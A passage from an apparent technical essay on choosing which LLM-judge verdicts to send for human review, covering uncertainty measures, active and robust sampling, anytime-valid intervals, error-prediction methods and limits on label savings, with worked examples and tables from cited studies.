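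The five labels nearly halved the ignorance about item 1 but hardly changed its total entropy, because most of that entropy was expected disagreement. A team ranking by total entropy would now get another label for item 1 before labelling item 2. Ranking by the information column puts item 2 first, because nobody has labelled it.

Trust in the judge can vary by item. Lail estimates it with a regression fitted to the labels already collected, using features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, and how similar the item is to ones that people have labelled. If the judge has predicted the pool badly on one kind of item, its prediction counts for less on the next item of that kind. In the dice experiment, where the truth was known exactly, the resulting estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's error and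 only 0.08 with true disagreement.

A team could also try to estimate the split from a panel of judges, counting disagreement between judges as ignorance and each judge's own uncertainty as ambiguity. However, small panels distort these estimates. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that many combinations of the two quantities can't occur in a panel of limited size, and that the ambiguity estimate must be larger than the ignorance estimate when confidence is high.

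For example, suppose five judges give "yes" an average probability of 95%. They disagree most if four give it 100% and one gives it 75%. Even then, the ignorance estimate is 0.12 bits and the ambiguity estimate is 0.16 bits, whatever the truth about the item. With 20 judges, one could give it 0% and the rest 100%, and the total uncertainty of 0.29 bits would all count as ignorance. So a small panel can make confident mistakes look like ambiguity, as well as miss the errors that all its members share.

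Entropy is only one way to measure uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the right measure depends on the decision a team has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. If the loss is squared error, the measure is the variance, and entropy is right only for a logarithmic loss on predicted probabilities. The paper also shows that the information term can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited labels.

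For squared error, Lail's model gives the value of one more label as

(1 − Σ *m*ⱼ²) / (α₀ + 1)²,

where α₀ is the total of the pseudo-labels and real labels. The squared term in the denominator means that existing evidence quickly reduces the value of another label. In the example, it gives 0.0093 for item 2 and 0.0044 for item 1 after five labels, so it also puts item 2 first.

### The test on human disagreement

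Lail tested the method on ChaosNLI's 3,113 sentence pairs. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how the 100 annotators had divided on each pair. Half of each pair's labels served as the truth. From the other half, the model first received between 0 and 10 labels per pair, and each ranking rule then chose 10% of the pairs (311) for further labels. The table shows the total error those labels removed, measured for each pair on the same 0-to-2 scale as in the dice experiment.

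| Which pairs to label first | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most information from one more label | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest value of one label under squared error | 12.7 |
| Largest expected squared error | 12.1 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |
| Highest entropy after adding the labels | 6.9 |

Ranking by information removed 83% more error than ranking by the entropy of the judge's prediction, a difference of 6.8 (95% interval 1.7 to 11.9). Ranking by entropy or stated confidence, the signals most review pipelines use, did no better than picking pairs at random.

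But reviewing the pairs with the fewest labels needs no model and did almost as well as the full method, with a difference of 0.7 (interval −6.3 to 7.1). The only rules that did well were the four that take account of the number of existing labels. This is because the fitted trust was nearly the same for every pair, at about five labels, so the number of real labels was the main difference between well-known and poorly known pairs.

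This limits how far the result applies to an ordinary review queue. If nobody has labelled any of the items, picking those with the fewest labels is the same as picking at random. Lail points out that when every item has equal evidence behind it, ranking by information gives nearly the same order as ranking by entropy, which was no better than random here. The method could do better only if the judge were much more reliable on some kinds of item than on others and the regression could detect the difference. Lail couldn't test that with ChaosNLI and knows of no public dataset that would make it possible.

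In simulations where items differed only in how many labels they already had, ranking by entropy lost about 35 percentage points of the achievable error reduction. It lost nothing compared with Lail's ranking when the items had equal evidence. When the judge's reliability also varied widely, Lail's ranking was up to 81 points better, though the size of such gains depends on how the simulation is built.

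The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline comparison suggests. Lail's planned test of the squared-error rule was inconclusive, with an advantage over entropy of 4.5 and an interval from −2.2 to 9.4. The comparison that gives 83% was exploratory, one of several among the rules. The advantage persisted at a 20% budget, where it was 12.8, but results at budgets below 10% were inconclusive.

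The choice of dataset may also have hurt entropy's performance. Nie and colleagues included these pairs because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label, so nearly all of them were contentious. In a more ordinary dataset, with many items on which everyone agrees, reviewers could at least use entropy to skip the obvious ones.

### Ambiguity that clearer instructions can remove

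More labels can't reduce ambiguity, but clearer criteria can. If the shop decides that "helpful" includes tone, raters will disagree less about reply 7 and every reply like it. Some of the recorded disagreement may not be real. Guerdan and colleagues trace part of it to lapses of attention and part to the forced choices described earlier. Uncertain annotators for ChaosNLI were instructed to choose the best category, so its measured disagreement probably includes both real disagreement and the effects of forced choices.

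Bachar and colleagues' moderation system tries to tell such cases apart. The model can answer "yes" or "no", or report that the evidence is inconclusive or the policy doesn't settle the case. Items with missing evidence go to senior reviewers, and gaps in the policy lead to an update of the guidelines.

Bachar and colleagues label these cases in almost the opposite way from Lail. They call missing evidence aleatoric and a gap in the policy epistemic. Lail calls uncertainty aleatoric when a vague policy divides the raters, and epistemic when the judge can't predict the raters because it lacks their information. A team comparing such systems should therefore look at how they handle each item rather than how they label the uncertainty.

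## What a weak signal costs a human review budget

Teams use human reviews to correct individual verdicts before anyone acts on them, as when a shop checks its chatbot's replies before sending them. They also use reviews to estimate an average, such as a model's accuracy or the judge's error rate. A weak confidence signal still helps a little with correction, because reviewing the verdicts it flags catches somewhat more errors than reviewing a random sample. For estimation, a weak signal barely reduces the number of reviews needed, and a misleading one can make the estimate worse than ignoring confidence would.

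### Errors found in 100 reviews

This example uses the same numbers as for Judges A and B: 1,000 verdicts, 200 of them wrong, and 100 reviews. Reviewers find 20 errors if the verdicts are chosen at random and 100 if they are chosen with a perfect signal. If every error is equally harmful and reviewers fix all the errors they see, the gain from review is the number of errors found.

Working out what an imperfect signal finds requires an assumption about its shape. Let the judge's uncertainty follow a bell curve among the right verdicts, and a bell curve of the same width among the wrong ones, shifted upwards by *d* standard deviations. Then

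AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a shift of 0.36, and 0.80 to a shift of 1.19. The team reviews every verdict above a cut-off *t*, chosen so that

800 × (1 − Φ(*t*)) + 200 × (1 − Φ(*t* − *d*)) = 100.

The second term is the number of errors it finds.

| AUROC | Errors found | Random reviews needed to find as many | Error rate among the 900 accepted verdicts |
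|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 100 | 20.0% |
| 0.6 | 31 | 157 | 18.7% |
| 0.7 | 45 | 227 | 17.2% |
| 0.8 | 63 | 313 | 15.3% |
| 0.9 | 83 | 415 | 13.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 11.1% |

Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.61 when Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested it on short-answer grading. With a signal of that quality, 100 reviews find about as many errors as nearly 160 random ones, which is a real saving if the confidence scores are free. But the error rate among accepted verdicts only falls from 20% to under 19%.

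With an AUROC of 0.60, 77 of the 200 errors are in the more confident half of the verdicts, so reviewers who start with the least confident verdict would have to read 500 before reaching any of those errors. To catch 160 errors, they would need about 710 reviews with an AUROC of 0.60 and 450 with 0.80, compared with 800 if they chose verdicts at random.

These counts depend on the bell curves as well as on the AUROC. In the earlier example of a cheap judge checked against a stronger one, the confidence flag had a true AUROC of 0.605. It marked 142 items, and the cheap judge was wrong on 62 of them, so reviewing 100 of the marked items would find about 44 errors instead of 31. The flag picked out one group of errors well but was nearly useless for the rest. A team with a fixed budget should count the errors its signal finds at that budget rather than rely on the AUROC alone.

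### The error rate of the verdicts nobody checked

A team that reviews only its 100 least confident verdicts, with an AUROC of 0.60, will see an error rate of about 31%. The judge's overall error rate is 20%. The two are linked by

overall error rate = 0.1 × (rate among reviewed) + 0.9 × (rate among accepted),

and the team has no information about the last term. Its 31 errors are compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from 3.1%, if every accepted verdict is right, to 93.1%, if every one is wrong. It could guess that errors keep getting rarer as confidence rises, but it has no labels in the range where that guess matters.

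Leaving uncertain items out of an evaluation can also bias a comparison of models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, warn that this can happen when a judge is allowed to abstain and its abstentions are related to how well a model performs. For example, suppose a judge is confident on 800 answers from each of two models and unsure on 200. Model A is right on 90% of the confident items and 70% of the unsure ones, and model B on 92% and 40%. A is more accurate overall, by 86% to 82%, but B scores higher if only the confident items are counted.

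The remedy is to use part of the budget to review a random sample of the verdicts the team would otherwise accept. If the team reviews the 80 least confident verdicts and 20 drawn at random from the other 920, each verdict in the random sample represents 46. Suppose reviewers find 26 errors among the least confident verdicts and 4 in the random sample. The estimated total is 26 + 4 × 46 = 210 errors, or 21% of the 1,000 verdicts.

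The table shows what different splits would achieve on average with an AUROC of 0.60. The margin is for the judge's overall error rate.

| Least confident verdicts reviewed | Random reviews of the rest | Errors found | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 31 | No estimate |
| 80 | 20 | 29 | ±16 points |
| 50 | 50 | 27 | ±10 points |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | ±7 points |

Moving 20 reviews to the random sample means finding about two fewer errors, because a weak signal finds few more errors than random selection. The sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate among accepted verdicts, but it would reveal a very high one. With a strong signal, the same move would miss more errors and be harder to justify.

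The team needs to know each item's probability of being picked. A reviewer who checks a few confident verdicts that seem interesting may find errors, but nobody can tell how many other verdicts each of those represents.

### Giving every item its own chance of review

Splitting the verdicts into two groups is a simple case of a more general method. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each item its own probability of review, π, based on how uncertain the model is about it. Let *J* be the judge's score, *R* the human label, and *ξ* a marker that is 1 if a person reviews the item and 0 if not. Their estimate of the average human label over *N* items is

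(1/*N*) × Σ [*J*ᵢ + (*R*ᵢ − *J*ᵢ) × *ξ*ᵢ/πᵢ].

Every item contributes the judge's score, and a reviewed item also contributes a correction, multiplied by 1/π to stand in for similar items that went unreviewed, where π is the item's chance of review. If the judge accepts a wrong answer (*J* = 1, *R* = 0) and π is 0.1, the item contributes 1 − 1/0.1 = −9 if reviewed and 1 if not. The average is 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0, which is the right label. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is, provided every π is above zero.

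A bad judge or a bad signal shows up in the variance instead, which is

(1/*N*) × (Var(*R*) + E[*e*² × (1/π − 1)]),

where *e* is the judge's error. The choice of items affects only the term E[*e*²/π]. For a fixed average π, this term is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error:

π ∝ √E[*e*² given the item].

To see why, let *u* be that root and *b* = E[π] be the average review rate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[*u*²/π] × E[π] is at least (E[*u*])². The error term is therefore at least (E[*u*])²/*b*, with equality when π is proportional to *u*.

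### A good signal saves less than a bad one costs

Suppose half the items have an expected squared error of 0.1 and the other half have 0.3. For yes-or-no verdicts, those are error rates of 10% and 30%. The team can label 10% of all items.

| How the team sets the review rates | Rate, 10% group | Rate, 30% group | E[*e*²/π] |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every item | 10% | 10% | 2.00 |
| In proportion to the root of the error rate | 7.3% | 12.7% | 1.87 |
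| The same rates with the groups swapped | 12.7% | 7.3% | 2.44 |
| In proportion to the error rate itself | 5% | 15% | 2.00 |
| An even mix of the first and fourth rules | 7.5% | 12.5% | 1.87 |

The optimal rule lowers the error term by 0.13, while an inverted signal raises it by 0.44, more than three times as much. An inverted signal is plausible, since the judge in the dice experiment tended to be more confident when its error was larger.

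Suppose there are 10,000 items and the true average is 50%. With 1,000 human labels and uniform sampling, the 95% margin of error is 2.8 percentage points. The optimal rule narrows it to 2.7. The inverted rule widens it to 3.1, almost the same as the team would get by averaging 1,000 human labels and ignoring the judge.

Gains and losses both grow when items' error rates differ more. With error rates of 1% and 39%, the average is still 20%, but the optimal rule lowers the error term from 2.00 to 1.31. Swapping the two groups' review rates raises it to 7.1, and most of that increase comes from errors on items that had little chance of review. If one of 1,000 items has a 1% chance of review and a reviewer draws it and finds an error, that label moves the estimated accuracy by 10 percentage points.

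Reviewing items in proportion to their chance of being wrong, as in the fourth row of the table, is exactly as good for estimation as uniform sampling, whatever the error rates are. This samples the safe items too rarely, and the large weights on the few errors found there cancel the benefit. Zrnic and Candès use this kind of rate for yes-or-no labels, but they also mix in some uniform sampling, partly to keep any probability from getting too close to zero. In this example, an even mix of the two is almost as good as the optimal rule.

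In Zrnic and Candès's experiments, most of the savings in human labels came from using a model's predictions at all. To estimate how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election, they trained a model on survey respondents' backgrounds. Active sampling needed over 85% fewer labels than a plain average of human answers, but only about 25% fewer than uniform sampling with the same model. When they estimated how income varies with age, they trained a separate model to predict the size of the errors, and active sampling needed over 60% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

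When the survey model was trained on only ten people, active sampling did worse than uniform sampling. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers fixed this. Active sampling then needed about 40% fewer labels than with the original model and 30% fewer than uniform sampling, which implies that with the original model it needed roughly a sixth more labels than uniform sampling.

### How much errors vary between items

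The judge's own calls cost money too, so a team also has to decide how many items to judge and what share of them to label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best answer for a fixed total budget. If a judge call costs *c* and a human label costs *C*, the best fixed labelling rate is

√((*c*/*C*) × E[*e*²] / (Var(*R*) − E[*e*²])),

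as long as the judge's squared error is clearly smaller than the variance of the labels. Otherwise the team should label everything. Suppose the true average is 50% and a judge call costs a hundredth of a label. If the judge is wrong on 10% of items, the formula says to label about 8% of them, and the total cost is half that of using people alone. If the judge is wrong on 20%, the rate rises to 20% and the saving shrinks to 12%.

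Varying the sampling rate between items can improve on a uniform rate only if the expected squared error differs between them. Angelopoulos and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where they controlled how much it differed. For yes-or-no labels, the variance of the error rate across items can't exceed *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the overall error rate, so active sampling has little variation to use when the judge is accurate.

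Their tests on real data included Attributed Question Answering (AQA), where people had labelled whether an answer was both correct and supported by a document. They also estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. There, the "expensive" label was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap judge was a small model trained to predict those verdicts. The cheap judge's uncertainty was *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* was its predicted probability.

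On AQA and the ordinary Chatbot Arena data, active sampling was only slightly better than the best fixed rate. To make the items differ more, the researchers kept only the quarter of Chatbot Arena comparisons with the lowest estimated uncertainty and the quarter with the highest. Active sampling then had a clearer advantage. They call this split "partly manipulated", and most teams' data would include the items in between.

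The fixed rate gave substantial savings in all the experiments. On the ordinary Chatbot Arena data, active sampling reached a typical error of 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone would need. The fixed rate was nearly as good there, so most of that saving came from having a cheap judge whose labels closely matched the expensive one's.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested a rule that used the cheap judge's actual error on every item. It often did much better than the rules based on estimated uncertainty, and they conclude that better uncertainty estimates are a promising goal. They are probably right, but the comparison overstates how much improvement is possible. In the two-group example, a rule based on actual errors would review only the wrong verdicts and lower the error term to 0.4. A confidence signal could at best match a rule based on each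 item's exact chance of error, which would lower the term only to 1.87.

### Blending a doubtful signal with random sampling

A team usually doesn't know in advance whether its signal is good enough to help. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, propose choosing a blend of active and uniform sampling from the data. Their preferred blend is

π ∝ (active rate)^(1 − *ρ*) × (uniform rate)^*ρ*,

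where *ρ* = 0 gives pure active sampling and *ρ* = 1 gives pure uniform sampling. The team labels an initial batch, uses it to estimate how large the judge's errors are on different items, and picks the *ρ* with the lowest estimated variance. Because those error estimates may themselves be wrong, the method can also choose the *ρ* that does best in the worst case within a set range of mistakes. The less the team can trust its estimates, the closer this comes to uniform sampling.

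They prove that, with enough data to estimate *ρ* well, the blend is at least as good as both pure strategies. It can beat both when the signal is accurate. If the active rate is proportional to the chance of error, setting *ρ* to 0.5 makes the blended rate proportional to the square root of that chance, which is the optimal rule.

Li, Zrnic and Candès returned to the post-election survey with a predictor trained on little data. They measured each method by its effective sample size, the number of uniform labels that would give the same precision. Plain active sampling had a smaller effective sample size than the number of labels it used, so it was worse than uniform sampling, and its results varied much more from run to run. The blend did better than both. When they based the review rates on a separate estimate of the errors, plain active sampling overtook uniform sampling only as the initial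 batch grew.

Their tests on text are closer to a judge's work. GPT-4o labelled articles for political bias, online requests for politeness and headlines for misinformation, and stated its confidence in each label. The researchers set each item's review rate in proportion to 1 minus that confidence. Plain active sampling often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident on some items, which made their review rates tiny. The blend was essentially never worse than either alternative. It still depends on how large a mistake it allows for, and the authors say a poor choice can bring it too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

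Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, examined a similar mix of an uncertainty-based rate and a constant one. The intervals tended to be narrowest when nearly all the weight was on the constant rate. If that result holds widely, a simple random sample combined with the judge's scores is a sensible default, and a team should ask for evidence before replacing it with a confidence-based sample.

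### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Teams like to watch an estimate as labels come in and stop labeling once it is precise enough. Ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid for this, because a 95% interval has its stated coverage only when the sample size is fixed in advance. Checking after every label gives a team many chances to stop when the estimate happens to be misleading.

A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval at every point in time, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler for each possible value of the average. Each gambler starts with €1 and bets against that value as the labels arrive. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches €20 is at most 5%. The team discards every value whose gambler has reached €20, and the remaining values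 form the interval.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with active sampling. The researchers estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences on 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, using three cheaper models to guide the human audits. The true agreement rate was about 62%. The table compares their method with robust sampling, the strongest alternative, which they adapted to allow continuous monitoring.

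| Task | Width of the interval | Labels, Gao and colleagues | Labels, robust sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human preferences | 0.10 | 870 | 1,100 |
| Political leaning of news articles | 0.10 | 483 | 566 |
| Political leaning of news articles | 0.06 | 1,032 | 1,342 |
| Share of headlines with misinformation | 0.10 | 616 | 742 |

Gao and colleagues don't take the review rate from the judges' confidence. They use the labels collected so far to learn two things about each item: the average human label to expect, and how much human labels vary around it. They then review items in proportion to the standard deviation of the label. This differs from the earlier optimal rule because

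expected squared error = variance of the human label + (bias of the judge)²,

and their method learns to correct the bias. If a judge always scores one kind of item 0.3 too high, the earlier rule keeps sending those items to people, while this one learns the correction and moves on.

In a simulation with three judges, Gao and colleagues changed only how they chose items for review. Their learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach a width of 0.06, nearly matching a rule that used the true standard deviations. Choosing items by the judges' average uncertainty worked about as well as uniform sampling. Choosing them by disagreement between the judges, as many teams do, was markedly worse and would have wasted labels.

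Most of the advantage of Gao and colleagues' method seems to come from something other than its sampling. When all methods sampled uniformly, their way of combining labels and judge scores into an interval needed 36.4% fewer labels than standard prediction-powered inference to reach a width of 0.07. Part of that difference comes from the methods' different betting strategies. With the same betting strategy and well-calibrated predictions, the methods performed about equally, except that Gao and colleagues' method needed fewer labels for the narrowest intervals.

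The guarantee holds even when all the judges make the same errors. In another simulation, the judges failed together on about 8% of items, yet coverage stayed above 95%. Every item had a known chance of review, so the guarantee didn't depend on the judges being right. It does assume that the human labels are right and that the kinds of items don't change over time.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies a similar idea to checking the labels in an existing dataset. Its method predicts how each label might need correcting and uses those predictions to choose which records people verify. The team can stop at any time, and in the paper's experiments the method typically reached the target precision with substantially fewer checks than other methods that allow this.

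### The most labels a judge can save

These methods all need some human labels, because a judge's raw average can be wrong however many items it rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%. Once a team has estimated the judge's two error rates from labelled answers, it can recover the true accuracy with the same correction used for imperfect human reviewers.

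A team can save some of its review budget if it can influence the mix of correct and wrong answers it labels. Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, such as ten answers of each kind, and then add more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, their variance formula implies that about 72% of the labels should go to correct answers, even though the judge makes more mistakes on wrong ones. With plenty of judge verdicts, that split needs about 17% fewer labels than an even one.

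Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method based on random samples can use a judge's yes-or-no verdicts to reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a share *r*², where *r* is the correlation between those verdicts and the true labels. A team that would have needed 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 1,000 × (1 − *r*²), even with unlimited verdicts.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and a judge accepts 850 of the right answers and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but *r*² is only 0.20, so it can replace just a fifth of the labels.

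Their main theorem covers the evaluation of new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, *r*² can't exceed 0.5, so using the judge can save at most half of the human labels. In their tests on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, the saving was often well below half and exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below half for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the saving was still below half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

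The larger savings in the other experiments are consistent with this. The survey model predicted people's opinions from their backgrounds, and the small judge on Chatbot Arena imitated another judge. Neither graded a model better at the task than itself. A judge can also save more than half when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

The theorem assumes that the team picks items for labelling uniformly at random, so picking them with a good enough confidence signal could in principle beat the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested a step in this direction by dividing the items into groups and correcting the judge's scores within each group. For the strongest models, this rarely saved more than half the labels compared with sampling from the same groups without a judge.

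## Training a separate predictor of judge error

Once a team has labelled some of a judge's verdicts, it can use them to learn where the judge tends to go wrong. It fits a second model that takes features *z* of an item and estimates

P(verdict is wrong given *z*).

The team then reviews the items with the highest estimates. If *z* is only the judge's confidence, this is recalibration, which can't improve the ranking unless higher confidence went with more errors. Adding other features can improve it. In the support example, the judge was confident about reply 2, which made an impossible delivery promise. But labels on other replies might show that its verdicts on delivery promises are often wrong, and a predictor could learn this even if the judge always reports high confidence.

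### Linear probes on the judge's activations

At each layer, a language model represents the text as a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds the results. Radharapu and colleagues trained one probe for each judge.

1. The judge compares two responses, writes its reasoning and gives a verdict. The prompt tells it to mention any doubts in its reasoning.
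2. A program saves the activations at the last token, from one layer in the first half or middle of the model.
3. The verdict gets the label 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training finds the weights that minimise the Brier score on 4,000 labelled verdicts.

Half the labels came from questions with checkable answers and half from human preferences. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to each verdict, but it needs access to the judge's activations, which providers of closed models don't offer.

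The table gives the average ECE for six judges. JudgeBench and RewardBench, a set of mostly easier comparisons, were not in the training data.

| Test data | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable questions | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Human preferences | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| JudgeBench | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| RewardBench | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The probe's confidence was too low on RewardBench, where judges averaged 86% accuracy, compared with 58% to 79% on the types of task used for training. Stated confidence is usually too high, so it was closer to the judges' accuracy on this easier test. Similarly, training the probe for Llama 70B with cross-entropy instead of the Brier score lowered its ECE from 0.12 to 0.07 on RewardBench but raised it from 0.06 to 0.22 on JudgeBench. Much of a probe's calibration therefore depends on whether its general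 level of confidence suits the new task.

The probe ranked verdicts barely better than stated confidence did. On JudgeBench its AUROC averaged 0.62 over seven judges, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.53 for token probability. For GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence had the higher AUROC. The calibration comparison also favours the probe, because it had 4,000 labels and the other signals had none. Platt scaling the other signals with the same labels would probably have closed part of the gap. A team has some reason to train a probe if it needs trustworthy probabilities, but much less if it only needs to choose verdicts for review.

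### VERDI and the structure of a judge's reasoning

Qi and colleagues' method, VERDI, works with closed models because it uses only the judge's written output. It prompts the judge to list the claims in a text, check each one against a source, and combine the results into a verdict. This prompt alone raised the judge's accuracy from 79% to 89% at deciding whether a text picks relevant skills for a job seeker.

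A program then computes three signals from the reasoning:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of steps whose own conclusion supports the final verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side.
- Evidence grounding is the share of quoted passages that really appear in the source, weighted by length.

VERDI also counts words, hedges such as "partially", negations and quotations. A logistic regression fitted to labelled verdicts uses all seven features to estimate the probability that a verdict is right. VERDI needs no extra calls to the judge.

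Suppose a text makes three claims about a candidate, and the judge finds support in the résumé for two of them. It answers "no" because a single invented claim is enough to fail the text. The claim-level margin is 2/3. Alignment is 1/3 by the definition above, although Qi and colleagues give 2/3 in a similar example. Either value suggests an inconsistency, even though the verdict follows the instructions exactly. The regression has to learn from labels how much weight to give this signal.

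The table compares AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini. The last five rows are criteria from the job site Indeed.

| Task | Stated confidence | Token probability | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | – | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Claims about Wikipedia articles | – | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Biomedical claims | – | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Does the text make claims about a candidate? | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Are its claims accurate? | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
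| Are the job details accurate? | – | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Does it pick relevant skills? | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Does it promise too much? | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

VERDI did best where the judge had to check facts against a document. It did worse than both other signals on whether a text makes any claims and on whether it promises too much. On the second criterion, it also did worse than chance. Neither criterion produces a chain of separate checks for VERDI to analyse. Both results also rest on few errors, about 6 and 19 respectively.

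VERDI's advantage over token probability is smaller than it looks, because VERDI learned from labels. With the same labels, a team could have learned to reverse the token-probability ranking on news summaries. Reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.63, closer to VERDI's 0.72. For Qwen3.5-27B on the same task, reversed token probability would reach 0.68, above VERDI's 0.64.

Most of VERDI's performance on Indeed's data came from its simplest features. Word and quotation counts alone had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the three structural signals and 0.83 for all seven features together. On the Wikipedia claims, the two groups had similar AUROCs separately (0.69 and 0.70) and a higher one combined (0.75).

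Qi and colleagues also simulated a review queue for GPT-5.4-mini. On three of Indeed's criteria, VERDI flagged 18% to 23% of verdicts and caught 71% to 88% of the errors. These figures use the best threshold for each criterion, so a team should expect worse results on new items. For the accuracy of claims, the flag's results imply an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the full ranking in cross-validation.

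VERDI can't detect an error when the reasoning and the verdict agree and are both wrong. On the Wikipedia claims, 59% of the judge's errors had an alignment of at least 0.8. The judge's error on reply 2 would probably also have high alignment, since nothing in the judge's reasoning would contradict the high score.

### A ranker trained on simulated annotators

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) develops a predictor for pairwise comparisons, where VERDI doesn't apply. The predictor uses simulated annotators, each created by showing the judge a few of one rater's choices so that the judge answers as that rater might.

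1. The team collects five labelled comparisons for each of five annotators.
2. For each new pair of responses, it prompts the judge with every possible selection of one annotator's examples. Five examples give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 selections, so five annotators give 155 prompts.
3. It records the probability that the judge assigns to the first response under each prompt.
4. A small neural network converts the 155 probabilities into one confidence value, *C*.

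Training uses pairs of items. The judge agreed with the human label on one item, with confidence *C*⁺, and disagreed on the other, with confidence *C*⁻. The network should give the first item a higher value by at least a margin γ, so the loss for each pair is

log(1 + exp(−(*C*⁺ − *C*⁻ − γ) / 0.1)).

This trains the network directly for a high AUROC. A larger margin γ is harder to achieve on the training data, but it shrinks the complexity term in the upper bound that Jin and colleagues prove on misranking among new pairs. Their method therefore adjusts γ during training to balance the two effects. The proof assumes independent pairs, but they drew 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 examples, so many pairs share an example. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the trained network, though it does motivate the method.

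A separate network was fitted for each judge and dataset. The table shows the AUROC averaged over five judges with between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Token probability | Simulated annotators, untrained average | Trained, no margin | Trained, adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
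| Chatbot Arena | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The adaptive margin gave the best ranking in all 20 combinations of judge and dataset. Jin and colleagues measured stated confidence only for the two smallest judges. For those judges, its AUROC averaged 0.58, compared with 0.59 for token probability and 0.68 for the trained ranker.

This improves ranking more clearly than the linear probe did, but it takes 155 judge calls per item, compared with five for the untrained average. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of the extra prompts from that of the 3,000 labels. A team could test this by training the same network on the five original probabilities. It might also be able to use a much stronger judge for the price of 155 calls to a small one.

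### Whether the judge can solve the task itself

A predictor can also use information from outside the verdict, such as whether the judge can do the task it is judging. Gozel (2026) tried this on four small Python tasks in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*.

In each run, a model wrote 96 programs in 12 rounds, starting each new round from the two best programs of the previous one. Half of a program's score came from unit tests and half from an LLM judge. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Separately, each judge tried to solve each task three times.

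| Task | Judge | Judge's own correct solutions | Wrong programs with high scores, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 90 and 93 (two runs) |
| Merging intervals | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 |
| Parsing durations | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 3 | 37 and 41 (two runs) |

On the interval task, Opus found the faulty line, described what the line did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Haiku, the smaller and cheaper model, could solve the task and was rarely fooled. So a judge's general ability may be a poor guide to its reliability on a particular task.

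Gozel also tested commit-first judging, in which the judge writes its own solution before seeing any program and then compares each program with that solution. With Opus as the judge, this reduced the number of wrong programs with high scores to zero in both runs of the interval task. On the duration task, the number rose to 50 and 75 because the judge was comparing programs with its own wrong solution.

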